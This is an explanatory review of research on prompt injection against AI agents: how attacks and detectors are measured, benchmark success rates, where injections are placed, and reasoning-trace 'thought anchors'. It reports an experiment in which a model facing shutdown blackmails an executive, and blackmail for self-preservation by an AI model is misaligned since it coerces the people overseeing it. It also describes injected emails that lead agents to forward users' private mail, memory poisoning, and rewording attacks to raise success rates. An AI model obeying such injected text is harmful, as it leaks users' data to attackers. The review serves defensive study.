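# Prompt injection and positions of disproportionate influence in AI agents

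## What are prompt injection, attention and influence?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models. The attacker places text in a model's input to make the model follow someone other than its developer or user. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as an email client or a web browser and reading their results. Agents are the most exposed to prompt injection because any of those results may contain text that a stranger wrote. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, write that the field widely regards injection through tool results as the top security threat to AI agents.

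Some researchers have looked for signs of prompt injection inside the model. Their reasoning is roughly that if an injected sentence takes over an agent, it probably received a large share of the model's attention, or at least had a large influence on the output. Attention here means the weights by which the model draws information from earlier text, and a sentence has a large influence if the output would have changed a lot without it. Measuring either one might then expose the attack. But attention and influence are different quantities, and an injection can be present in a model's input without succeeding.

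Researchers distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection by who delivers the attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which the end user deliberately types the malicious input. The user is attacking the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in an outside source, such as an email or a document, which the model later retrieves. The user has asked for something harmless and may not know the text is there.

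### One pass through the agent loop

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a user who regularly asks Gemini to summarize and categorize unread emails. The agent handles the request in four steps.

1. The user types the request. The surrounding software places it after the developer's instructions and a list of available tools, and runs the model on the whole text.
2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments. The software executes the call.
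3. The mail server returns the unread emails. This is the tool result, and the software appends it to everything that came before. One of the emails came from an attacker.
4. The software runs the model again on the longer text, and the model produces its next action. Normally that is the summary. If the injection works, it is a second tool call, which forwards the user's private emails to the attacker.

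Shi and colleagues write the last step as y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)). The model M receives the user's request, some private data and the attacker's text in one combined prompt, and returns the output y. The attacker controls only x_adv and must write it without seeing the private data they want, though they may know roughly what the user tends to ask for. Success is 1 only if y contains the attacker's intended function call, with the private data in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

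That definition separates injection presence, which means that the input contains an injected instruction, from compromise, which means that the model follows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test showing that the first can occur without the second. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment that included a simulated message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. Both models tested found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. A perfect detector of injection presence would have raised about as many alarms for one model as for the other, even though only Sol followed the instructions.

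Whether a sentence is a prompt injection depends on more than its wording, so a filter that examines the sentence alone cannot always tell. Chang and colleagues imagine a document with a line telling the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. That line is content to describe if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender also matters. A request for confidential financial details may be routine from a colleague and an attack from an outsider.

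### Why trusted and untrusted text arrive together

Before a language model runs, software turns the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier tool calls and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers put special marker tokens between these parts and train the model to treat the parts differently. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the model applies the same arithmetic to a token from a stranger's email as to a token from the user.

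Databases faced a similar problem but have a cleaner solution, because a program can send the command and the data separately and the database never executes the data. A language model has no separate channel for data, so it has to learn the distinction from examples. Shi and colleagues state that current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions from data. The agent also can't ignore tool results, since it needs them to do its job. Shi and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, which makes some sense because an injected instruction is, to the model, another instruction.

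### Attention

Inside the model, the tokens affect one another mainly through attention. The unit that does the work is the attention head. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each earlier token it computes another list called a key. It multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the products, which (after some rescaling) gives a score s for that earlier token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

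wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. Each earlier token also has a third list of numbers, called its value, and the head's output is the weighted average of these values.

Suppose an attention head draws on five earlier tokens, two from the user's instruction and three from a tool result. (A real head also gives some weight to the current token, but this example ignores it.) The instruction tokens score 2 and 1, and the tool-result tokens score 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 14.83. The instruction's share of the attention is (7.39 + 2.72) / 14.83, or 68%, and the tool result's share is 32%. The table shows two ways to change these shares.

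| Case | Instruction scores | Data scores | Instruction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool result | 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 68% |
| One data token scores higher | 2, 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 31% |
| Twenty more data tokens, all scoring 0 | 2, 1 | 1, then twenty-two 0s | 29% |

The instruction's scores are the same in every row, but its share falls because the weights have to sum to 1. In the second row, a single token draws the head's attention towards the data, as one might expect of an injection. In the third row, the data is longer, but no token in it stands out. The two drops are nearly the same size, so one could not distinguish an attack from a long email from the instruction's share alone.

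A real model also has many heads. The heads in each layer work in parallel, and each layer takes in the output of the one below. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a common size among small open models, has 1,024 heads, each with its own weights at every token, so no single number is "the model's attention". Getting one number requires choosing which heads to count and how to combine them. Detectors do this when they compute a focus score, which measures how much attention selected heads give to the trusted instruction.

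### Influence

Attention describes where a head draws information from, and influence describes what would change the output. The two can differ for several reasons.

A token's attention weight is an incomplete measure of its influence, partly because the head multiplies each weight by a value to produce its output. A token with a weight of 0.62 and a value of length 0.1 contributes about 0.06 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.23 and a value of length 5 contributes 1.15, almost twenty times as much. Also, by the middle of the model, the numbers stored at a token's position include information from the tokens before it, so a head that puts its weight on the last word of an email may in effect be drawing on the whole email, or on the user's request. Later layers may also not use the information a head has gathered.

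Researchers measure influence by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose an agent forwards private emails in 90 out of 100 runs when a certain message is in the inbox, and in 2 out of 100 after an experimenter deletes it. The message's influence on that action is 88 percentage points. Experimenters can also replace the text with something neutral or mask it. To mask a token, they can set its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight exactly zero and redistributes the weight among the other tokens. Changing one part of a model's computation to see whether its behavior changes is called a causal intervention. The method also works on the model's own written reasoning, where a sentence with disproportionate influence on what follows is called a thought anchor.

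Influence is closer than attention to what a defender wants to know, but measuring it requires extra runs of the model, and the results need interpretation. If two emails carry the same injected instruction and either one is enough to redirect the agent, deleting one changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence. Deletion can also disturb more than the experimenter intended. Chang and colleagues note that some defenses run the agent again with the user's task masked, to see what the outside text does by itself. If an attacker has made the injection conditional on the user asking for a particular thing, masking the task also hides the trigger.

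The result also depends on which output the experimenter measures. An ordinary email rightly has a large influence on a summary of the inbox, but it should have none on whether the agent forwards the inbox to a stranger.

### How researchers score attacks and detectors

Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of attempted injections that lead to compromise. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported, gave a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. If the attempts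 had been independent, a 17.8% chance per attempt would have made at least one success about 95% likely by the fifteenth attempt. The slower rise suggests that injections succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

Test results also depend on which attacks are included. Many studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in the tool results of simulated agents doing office, banking and travel tasks. Chang and colleagues sorted injections along nine dimensions, including whether the user can see the text and whether the attack is meant to persist in the agent's memory. They found that nine benchmarks together left 13% of the pairwise combinations of categories untested. When they generated variants of 40 AgentDojo office cases, some attacks succeeded that had failed in the original versions. A low attack success rate on a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence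 about attacks outside the benchmark than about those in it.

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An alarm on a harmless input is a false positive, and an attack that raises no alarm is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

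A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose its scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for attacks and one for harmless inputs. A threshold that catches 95% of the attacks will then also flag 5% of the harmless inputs. If the detector scans 100,000 tool results and one in a thousand carries an attack, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless results, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. The operator can raise the threshold until half of the alarms are real, with about 50 false positives, but the detector then misses half of the attacks.

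Harmless inputs outnumber attacks, and AUROC does not account for this. Interpreting it also depends on what the researchers counted as a positive. If they labeled every input containing an injection as an attack, a high AUROC shows that the detector can tell when an injection is present, but not whether it can distinguish a compromised agent from one that saw the injection and carried on with its work.

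### The threat in late 2026

These attacks work on deployed products. EchoLeak, listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, it showed that an indirect injection could extract data without any user interaction. Users therefore couldn't protect themselves by declining to click, which is the defense people usually count on. Chang and colleagues discuss another attack on the same product, which targets the assistant's long-term memory. Once a malicious rule from an untrusted source is in memory, it can reappear in a later session looking like trusted guidance.

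The newest models resist injection far better than their predecessors. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, 2026, OpenAI reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal automated test, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. Cross gives October figures for a sibling model, GPT-6 Sol, of 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones. If the indirect tests are comparable, Sol fails about fourteen times as often as Astra on indirect attacks, which matter most for agents.

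OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in its internal test, so an outside test is more informative. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large one, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government AI institutes. Using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests, OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeds 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who can send an agent one email can usually send it fifteen, so the 15-attempt rate is probably a better guide to the risk than the rate for a single attempt.

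Anthropic's results are lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was zero across 129 scenarios with browser agents. The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and Astra may come from different sets of attacks, so they can't be used to rank the two fairly.

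None of this is a guarantee. Shi and colleagues describe an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully remove the vulnerability, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. The models also keep changing. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026, and Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month.

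## Which sentences in a model's reasoning matter most?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, often over hundreds of sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Anchors* that a few of these sentences, which they called thought anchors, had an outsized influence on what the model wrote next. If all the sentences mattered about equally, it would be hard for any one of them to redirect the rest.

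They worked mainly with DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model with 48 layers and 1,920 attention heads. They tested it ten times on each of 1,000 math problems and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If the model always gets a problem right, no single sentence can make much difference. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. A trace is the full text of the model's reasoning on one attempt. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

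Another language model, GPT-4o, labeled each sentence by its function. About a third were active computation, such as multiplying two numbers. Others recalled a fact, proposed a plan, checked earlier work or expressed doubt. The researchers call the last category uncertainty management, and it includes sentences where the model writes "Wait" and backtracks.

### Resampling the reasoning

To measure how much a sentence matters, for example the 13th in a trace, Bogdan and colleagues keep the first twelve sentences and have the model write the rest 100 times, with a new 13th sentence each time. They also generate 100 continuations that keep the original 13th sentence, and compare the final answers in the two sets.

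Often the new sentence means the same as the old one, in which case the comparison says little. The researchers therefore keep only the runs where the replacement has a different meaning, according to a separate model that scores the similarity of sentences. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)) over all possible answers a, and it is zero when p and q are identical.

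In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the 13th sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply.

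Earlier researchers often measured importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer immediately. That method misses the importance of the 13th sentence, because at that point the model has proposed the conversion but not done it. When Bogdan and colleagues tried forced answers on all their traces, active computation seemed to matter most. With resampling, plans and expressions of doubt ranked higher. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually do the calculation anyway.

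### Receiver heads

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since an average trace could need more than 14,000 continuations. Attention weights take much less, because the model computes them whenever it processes the text. Bogdan and colleagues guessed that later sentences might attend heavily to the important ones, and that certain attention heads might specialize in this. They looked for such heads in four steps.

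1. They record the weight that each head gives from every token to every earlier token, then average these weights over each pair of sentences. A grid of thousands of tokens becomes a grid of about 144 sentences.
2. For each sentence, they average the attention it receives from all later sentences, leaving out the nearest four because nearby text tends to get attention anyway. Each head now has one score per sentence.
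3. They compute the kurtosis of the head's scores, which is high when a few sentences stand far above the others, and average it over the traces.
4. They rank the heads by kurtosis and take the top ones, 16 in the main analysis. These are the receiver heads. A sentence's average score across them is its receiver-head score.

To compute kurtosis, take each score's distance from the average score. Then divide the mean of the fourth powers of these distances by the square of the mean of their second powers:

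kurtosis = mean((x − x̄)⁴) / [mean((x − x̄)²)]²

The fourth power lets one large distance dominate the result. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts 3 so that a bell curve scores zero.

If a head gives one of ten sentences 55% of its attention and the other nine 5% each, the average is 10%. One sentence is 45 points above the average and nine are 5 points below it. The squares of these distances average 225, and the fourth powers average 410,625. Dividing 410,625 by 225² gives 8.1. The table compares this with other ways to divide the attention.

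| How ten sentences share the attention | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Five get 9% and five get 11% | 1.0 |
| One gets 55% and nine get 5% | 8.1 |
| Two get 30% and eight get 5% | 3.3 |
| One gets 14.5% and nine get 9.5% | 8.1 |

In the last row, the top sentence gets barely more attention than the rest, yet the kurtosis is the same as when one sentence gets more than half. This is because kurtosis measures how few sentences stand out, not how much attention they get. It can also reach higher values in longer texts, because one sentence that stands out among a hundred is a rarer exception than one among ten.

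Some heads behaved this way consistently. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems in half, the heads' kurtosis on the two halves correlated at r = 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the average was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement is not special to receiver heads.

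The researchers then tested whether the model needs these heads by disabling them while it worked on 32 problems. As a control, they disabled equal numbers of other heads in the same layers. The intact model got 64% of its answers right. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Accuracy fell to 49% with 256 receiver heads disabled and to 53% with 256 control heads disabled. With 512 disabled, more than a quarter of all the heads in the model, accuracy was 28% for receiver heads and 37% for control heads, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.02). Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the difference is clear only when many are disabled.

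It is also uncertain whether models acquire receiver heads by learning to reason. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, the version without reasoning training. But Bogdan and colleagues found no such difference with a second reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

### Suppressing attention to one sentence

Attention weights alone don't establish influence, so Bogdan and colleagues also ran a causal intervention. They masked attention to one sentence in every head and layer, so that no later token could draw on it directly, and measured how much the model's token predictions changed in each later sentence. This method aims to isolate one sentence's direct effect on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through other sentences.

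In the binary-digits trace, the method connected the sentence where the model first questioned 20 bits to the later one where it pointed out a conflict with 19, and to its explanation about leading zeros. Its weakness is that a model never encounters text with a sentence blanked out in normal use, so some of the change may be a reaction to the strange input.

### How far the measures agree

Plans and expressions of doubt ranked near the top in both resampling and receiver-head attention, and the same was true in the Llama model. Self-checking sentences were an exception, as they received a lot of attention from receiver heads but scored fairly low on importance in resampling.

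The measures correlate only weakly. Bogdan and colleagues used rank correlations, which compare how two measures rank the sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score correlated with its effect on later sentences at 0.22 when they measured the effect by resampling, and at 0.19 when they measured it by suppression. The resampling and suppression measures correlated with each other at 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. These correlations were positive in nearly all traces, so they are probably not due to chance, and noise in the resampling would lower them somewhat. Even so, the sentence with the most receiver-head attention would often not be the one with the most influence.

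A sentence's position in the trace also affects its attention score. A later sentence competes for attention with a larger number of earlier ones, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues had no reason to expect these effects to cancel. They found no sign in exploratory checks that position explained their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest sentences.

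### Later measures and criticisms

Resampling a single sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can make the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. The original measure gave all kinds of sentences roughly equal importance. When the researchers counted only traces where the idea never came back, plans stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

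Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to KL divergence because it ignores direction. On a question with two possible answers, a sentence that raises the chance of the right answer from 50% to 90% gets the same score, 0.51, as one that lowers it from 50% to 10%. They prefer the advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning, which is the chance of reaching a given answer after the sentence minus the chance before it. They also note that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when nearly all the replacements mean the same as the original, since few runs are left to compare.

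By their measure, few steps matter. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with extended reasoning switched off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. In correct solutions, expressions of doubt and self-checks were most likely to do this. With extended reasoning on, active computation and expressions of doubt were most likely to. Doubt is fairly consistently important across studies, but computation ranks low in some and high in others.

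Du and colleagues also found that a step's wording is a poor guide to its importance. In one geometry solution, two self-checks looked similar, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reached a similar conclusion by deleting steps from correct solutions in five models. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps they examined were enough to preserve the answer. A small classifier using the model's internal activations distinguished these steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, did so at most 60% of the time. Neither a step's position nor its category was a good predictor of its importance, and the researchers' attempt to sort the essential steps by function was inconclusive.

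In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) used receiver heads to try to stop competitors from training models on another model's published reasoning. They deleted thought anchors from the reasoning traces, and in one comparison this damaged the model trained on them more than deleting random sentences did. But their method first chooses sentences by category, starting with expressions of doubt, and uses the receiver-head score only to rank sentences within a category. The result is therefore better evidence that the categories identify important sentences than that the receiver-head scores do.

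They also report that active computation was the most common kind of anchor, but they categorized sentences by keyword and labeled every sentence without a match as active computation. A more useful result is that two different models, each using its own receiver heads, ranked the sentences of the same traces similarly. The rank correlation was 0.70 on math even before one had trained on the other's output. Both models' heads evidently respond to some of the same features of the text, though sentence position could explain part of the agreement.

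### Sentences the model did not write

*Thought Anchors* examines only sentences that the model wrote itself while solving math problems. An injected instruction is text the model reads, written by someone with a different aim. Such an instruction might work as an anchor, but the study doesn't test that.

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into a model's reasoning about blackmail to see if doubts or ethical concerns would change its decision. Sentences they wrote by hand, or took from another model or another trace, had effects close to zero. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. The model often ignored the foreign sentences or soon returned to its earlier line of thought. In math, however, it ignored handwritten sentences less often than its own, so it does not always resist foreign text more. An attacker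 who controls only a tool result cannot write inside the model's reasoning, as this experiment did, but can inject text that imitates reasoning.

Outside text can also influence an answer without producing an obvious anchor. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors a certain wrong answer. They chose 40 traces where the model gave the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint, then added longer and longer portions of each trace to a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the increase.

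Du and colleagues saw a more extreme version in Qwen3-1.7B, which they asked to judge whether people had behaved badly in 100 everyday situations. Adding a cue to the prompt raised the model's agreement with the suggested verdict from 37% to 95%. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final verdict, but with the cue only 15% did. In most cued responses the verdict was nearly certain before the reasoning began, so searching the reasoning for influential sentences would have found none.

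## Does it matter where an injection appears?

The position of an injection can mean the step of the task at which the agent encounters it (such as the first tool result or the tenth), its place at the start, middle or end of that result, or the type of source the result comes from, such as an email, a web page or a code file. Researchers have found differences for all three, but these vary a lot between models, and some mostly reflect whether the agent read the injection at all.

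### The step of the task

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to build 28 simulated software systems, such as a hospital billing system, and tested agents on 87 tasks averaging about 16 steps. In one experiment, they kept the style of injection the same and varied how early the agent would encounter it, and earlier injections succeeded more often. They report the size of the effect only in a chart.

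An early injection has advantages mostly unrelated to how the model treats it. It stays in the agent's input for the rest of the task, so the agent has more steps in which to act on it. The agent is also more likely to reach it. Mou and colleagues selected places that agents had read in runs without an attack, but an agent can take a different route in another run and miss an injection placed later in the task.

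*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. Rashidi wrote 20 tasks, each with a sequence of three tools, and put an injection in the result of one tool at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the attack success rate was 60% at the first tool, 20% at the second and 10% at the third. But the agent often answered the user before calling the later tools, so it never saw the injections in their results.

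| Tool carrying the injection | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Runs that followed it | Success rate among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |

Most of the drop between the first and second tools comes from runs that never got to the injection. The 29% at the third tool looks more like a real change in behavior, but it represents only two runs out of seven. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7, so the difference could easily be chance. In one of those two runs, the agent had also called the third tool first. Rashidi suggests that reading harmless results earlier may keep the agent focused on its task, but lists other explanations, including that tasks that reach a third tool differ from those that don't.

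Rashidi also reports a rate of 0% at the fourth and fifth tools. No task needed more than three tools, so agents rarely called a fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 0% at every position, partly because it often answered without calling any tools. With the injection in the first tool's result, it called no tools in 9 of 20 runs.

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by counting only runs in which the agent had read the injection. They had GPT-5.4 do one office task, reading its four sources in all 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in total. The success rate was 6.8% when the agent read the injected source first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read that source second, third and fourth. The 95% confidence intervals overlap and the rates don't decline steadily. This is fairly good evidence against a large timing effect in that model and task,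 though with rates this low the experiment could miss a modest effect.

The length of the whole task may matter more. GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of the injections it read in coding jobs with one part, 12.2% in jobs with two or three parts, and 10.7% in jobs with four or five.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operated a computer by looking at screenshots. An early injection was visible in the first screenshot, for example as the first email in the inbox, and a late one appeared in a later screenshot, for example as the last email. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections, while its successor, Sonnet 3.7, was more vulnerable to early ones.

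The conflict with *ToolHazard* could come from differences in design. Mou and colleagues' agents read text from software tools during long tasks, while Cao and colleagues' agents looked at inboxes and chats, where moving an injection from the first message to the last also changes its place in a list. The models and injection wording also differed. The reversal between the two Sonnets may just be noise. The email and messaging platforms make up only about 69 of the benchmark's 306 cases, and in the main test on email, Sonnet 3.7's rate of attempting the injected task had a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points across three repeats. These results don't support a general rule about early or late injections, and both Sonnets are now well out of date.

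### The place within a tool result

Research on position in long inputs began with ordinary questions rather than attacks. In 2023, researchers showed that models answering questions from many documents used information in the middle less well than information at the beginning or end, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the effect to the mix of tasks in training, where tasks that require recalling distant text favor the beginning and those that depend on recent text favor the end. The pattern varies between models, and according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some lean towards the beginning and others towards the end. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents, most models did best in the middle when the task was to fill in a missing sentence.

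Newer models have largely overcome the original problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document among five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, the gap was 6.8 points.

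Position still matters in a harder test. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put a math problem either at the end or in the middle of a long input. When the rest of the input consisted of solved problems, three of the four newest models scored at most four points lower with the problem in the middle, even in inputs of 64,000 tokens. When it consisted of unsolved problems, all four scored between 16 and 56 points lower, depending on the model and the length. Each condition had only 50 problems, but drops at the upper end of that range are too large to be noise.

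This second test is closer to prompt injection, because the model has to work out which of many requests to act on. The five older models apparently often solved the wrong problem when the right one was in the middle. Of their wrong answers in that position, 76% matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when the right problem was at the end.

Two studies compared actual injections at different positions. Mou and colleagues found that injections in later fields of a tool result succeeded more often than those in earlier fields, again without giving figures in the text. Order may not be the cause, because the fields also differ in kind. One may hold a comment and another a description. Guo and colleagues placed the same injection at the start, middle and end of each source, and again counted only runs in which the agent had read it.

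| Setting and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

In coding, injections at the end were only 0.4 points more effective than those at the start, although Guo and colleagues describe the end's advantage as consistent. The only large gap is in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-5.4 followed 0.3% of the injections in the tool-use setting, so position could make little difference there.

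They suggest that text at the end has an advantage because it is closest to the agent's next action. If so, Mou and colleagues' two findings are compatible. An agent acts after each tool result, so the end of a result is close to the next action at any step of the task.

### The kind of source

The largest differences are between sources. Guo and colleagues built 30 tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 36 places where an outsider's text could appear. GPT-5.4 followed an injection in a project's documentation 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same injection in a code or data file. They call this the trust region effect, though they note that they measured only the model's behavior, not anything like trust inside it.

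The researchers tested seven injected goals in coding, and two of them account for most of the average effect. GPT-5.4 usually followed those two when they appeared in documentation. It never followed three of the others there, and it followed one slightly more often in code and data files than in documentation. When the researchers put the same text in the user's request, GPT-5.4 carried out four of the seven goals every time. So the model distinguishes between the user and a file, but not reliably.

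The pattern also differs between models. GPT-4o was most susceptible to injections in web pages, reviews and local files, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to those in shared documents and calendar entries. In coding, Gemini opened the main documentation files in under 5% of its runs, so its rate for those files is based on very few cases.

Differences between models are larger still. In coding, the same injected text had an overall success rate of 67% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% against GPT-5.4, 0.6% against GPT-5.6 and 0% against Claude Opus 5. Position can make little difference to GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 because they followed very few of these injections in any of the three settings. But at least one recent model is less resistant. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, followed 14.4% of the injections in coding and, like GPT-5.4, was more susceptible to injections in documentation than in code and data files.

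Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, compared injections in four places on a copy of LinkedIn, using three open models. The user asked the agent to find out from a person's profile where that person could legally work. Attacks succeeded, meaning the agent clicked an injected button or link, in 52% of runs when the injection was in the profile's "About" section and in 4% when it was in an unrelated post. When the user's request named the "About" section, the rates were 59% and 1%. The breakdown by model doesn't fully match these totals, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

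The gap is harder to interpret because the task sent the agent to the profile. An agent has much more reason to study the section where it expects to find the answer than to act on a stranger's post it sees on the way.

Cao and colleagues tested the role of the task more directly by keeping the injection in email and changing what the user asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the injected task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the injected instruction seemed less out of place. Some of the apparent differences between sources may also depend on how well the injection fits the agent's current task.

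### What this means for testing a defense

A test should record whether the agent read the injection and whether it followed it. Otherwise, a defense that makes the agent call fewer tools will look safer than it is. In Rashidi's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked safer than it was partly for this reason.

Testers also need to try several positions and report the worst result along with the average. Across the four places on the LinkedIn copy, the average success rate for requests that didn't name a section is about 24%. That is half the rate for the "About" section and six times the rate for an unrelated post. A defense for one position may also do nothing for another. Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool result, since it accounted for 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 18 compromises. But that share depends on how many tasks ended early, and Rashidi acknowledges that an attacker who knew about the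 defense could use a later result.

For the most resistant models, the main difficulty is sample size. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 5% one with 80% power at the usual significance level takes nearly 600 runs at each position, and few of these experiments come close. A low success rate at every position may also hold only for the wording tested. On 30 test cases, Guo and colleagues raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 0% to 33.3% by changing the injected text but not its location.

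Tests of detectors also need to control for location. If the injections in a test set always come at the end of a tool result and harmless instructions never do, a detector can get a high AUROC by responding to location alone.

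## Do successful injections capture the model's attention?

Successful injections tend to receive more attention than failed ones, at least in open models, where outside researchers can measure it. It is less clear whether the extra attention makes them succeed. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) blocked a model's attention to the injected text in the layers where it seemed to matter most, and about two thirds of the attacks that had succeeded still worked.

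### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, simple text tasks such as correcting grammar or spotting spam. Each input was an instruction followed by text to work on. In the attack versions, the text also contained an instruction to do something else.

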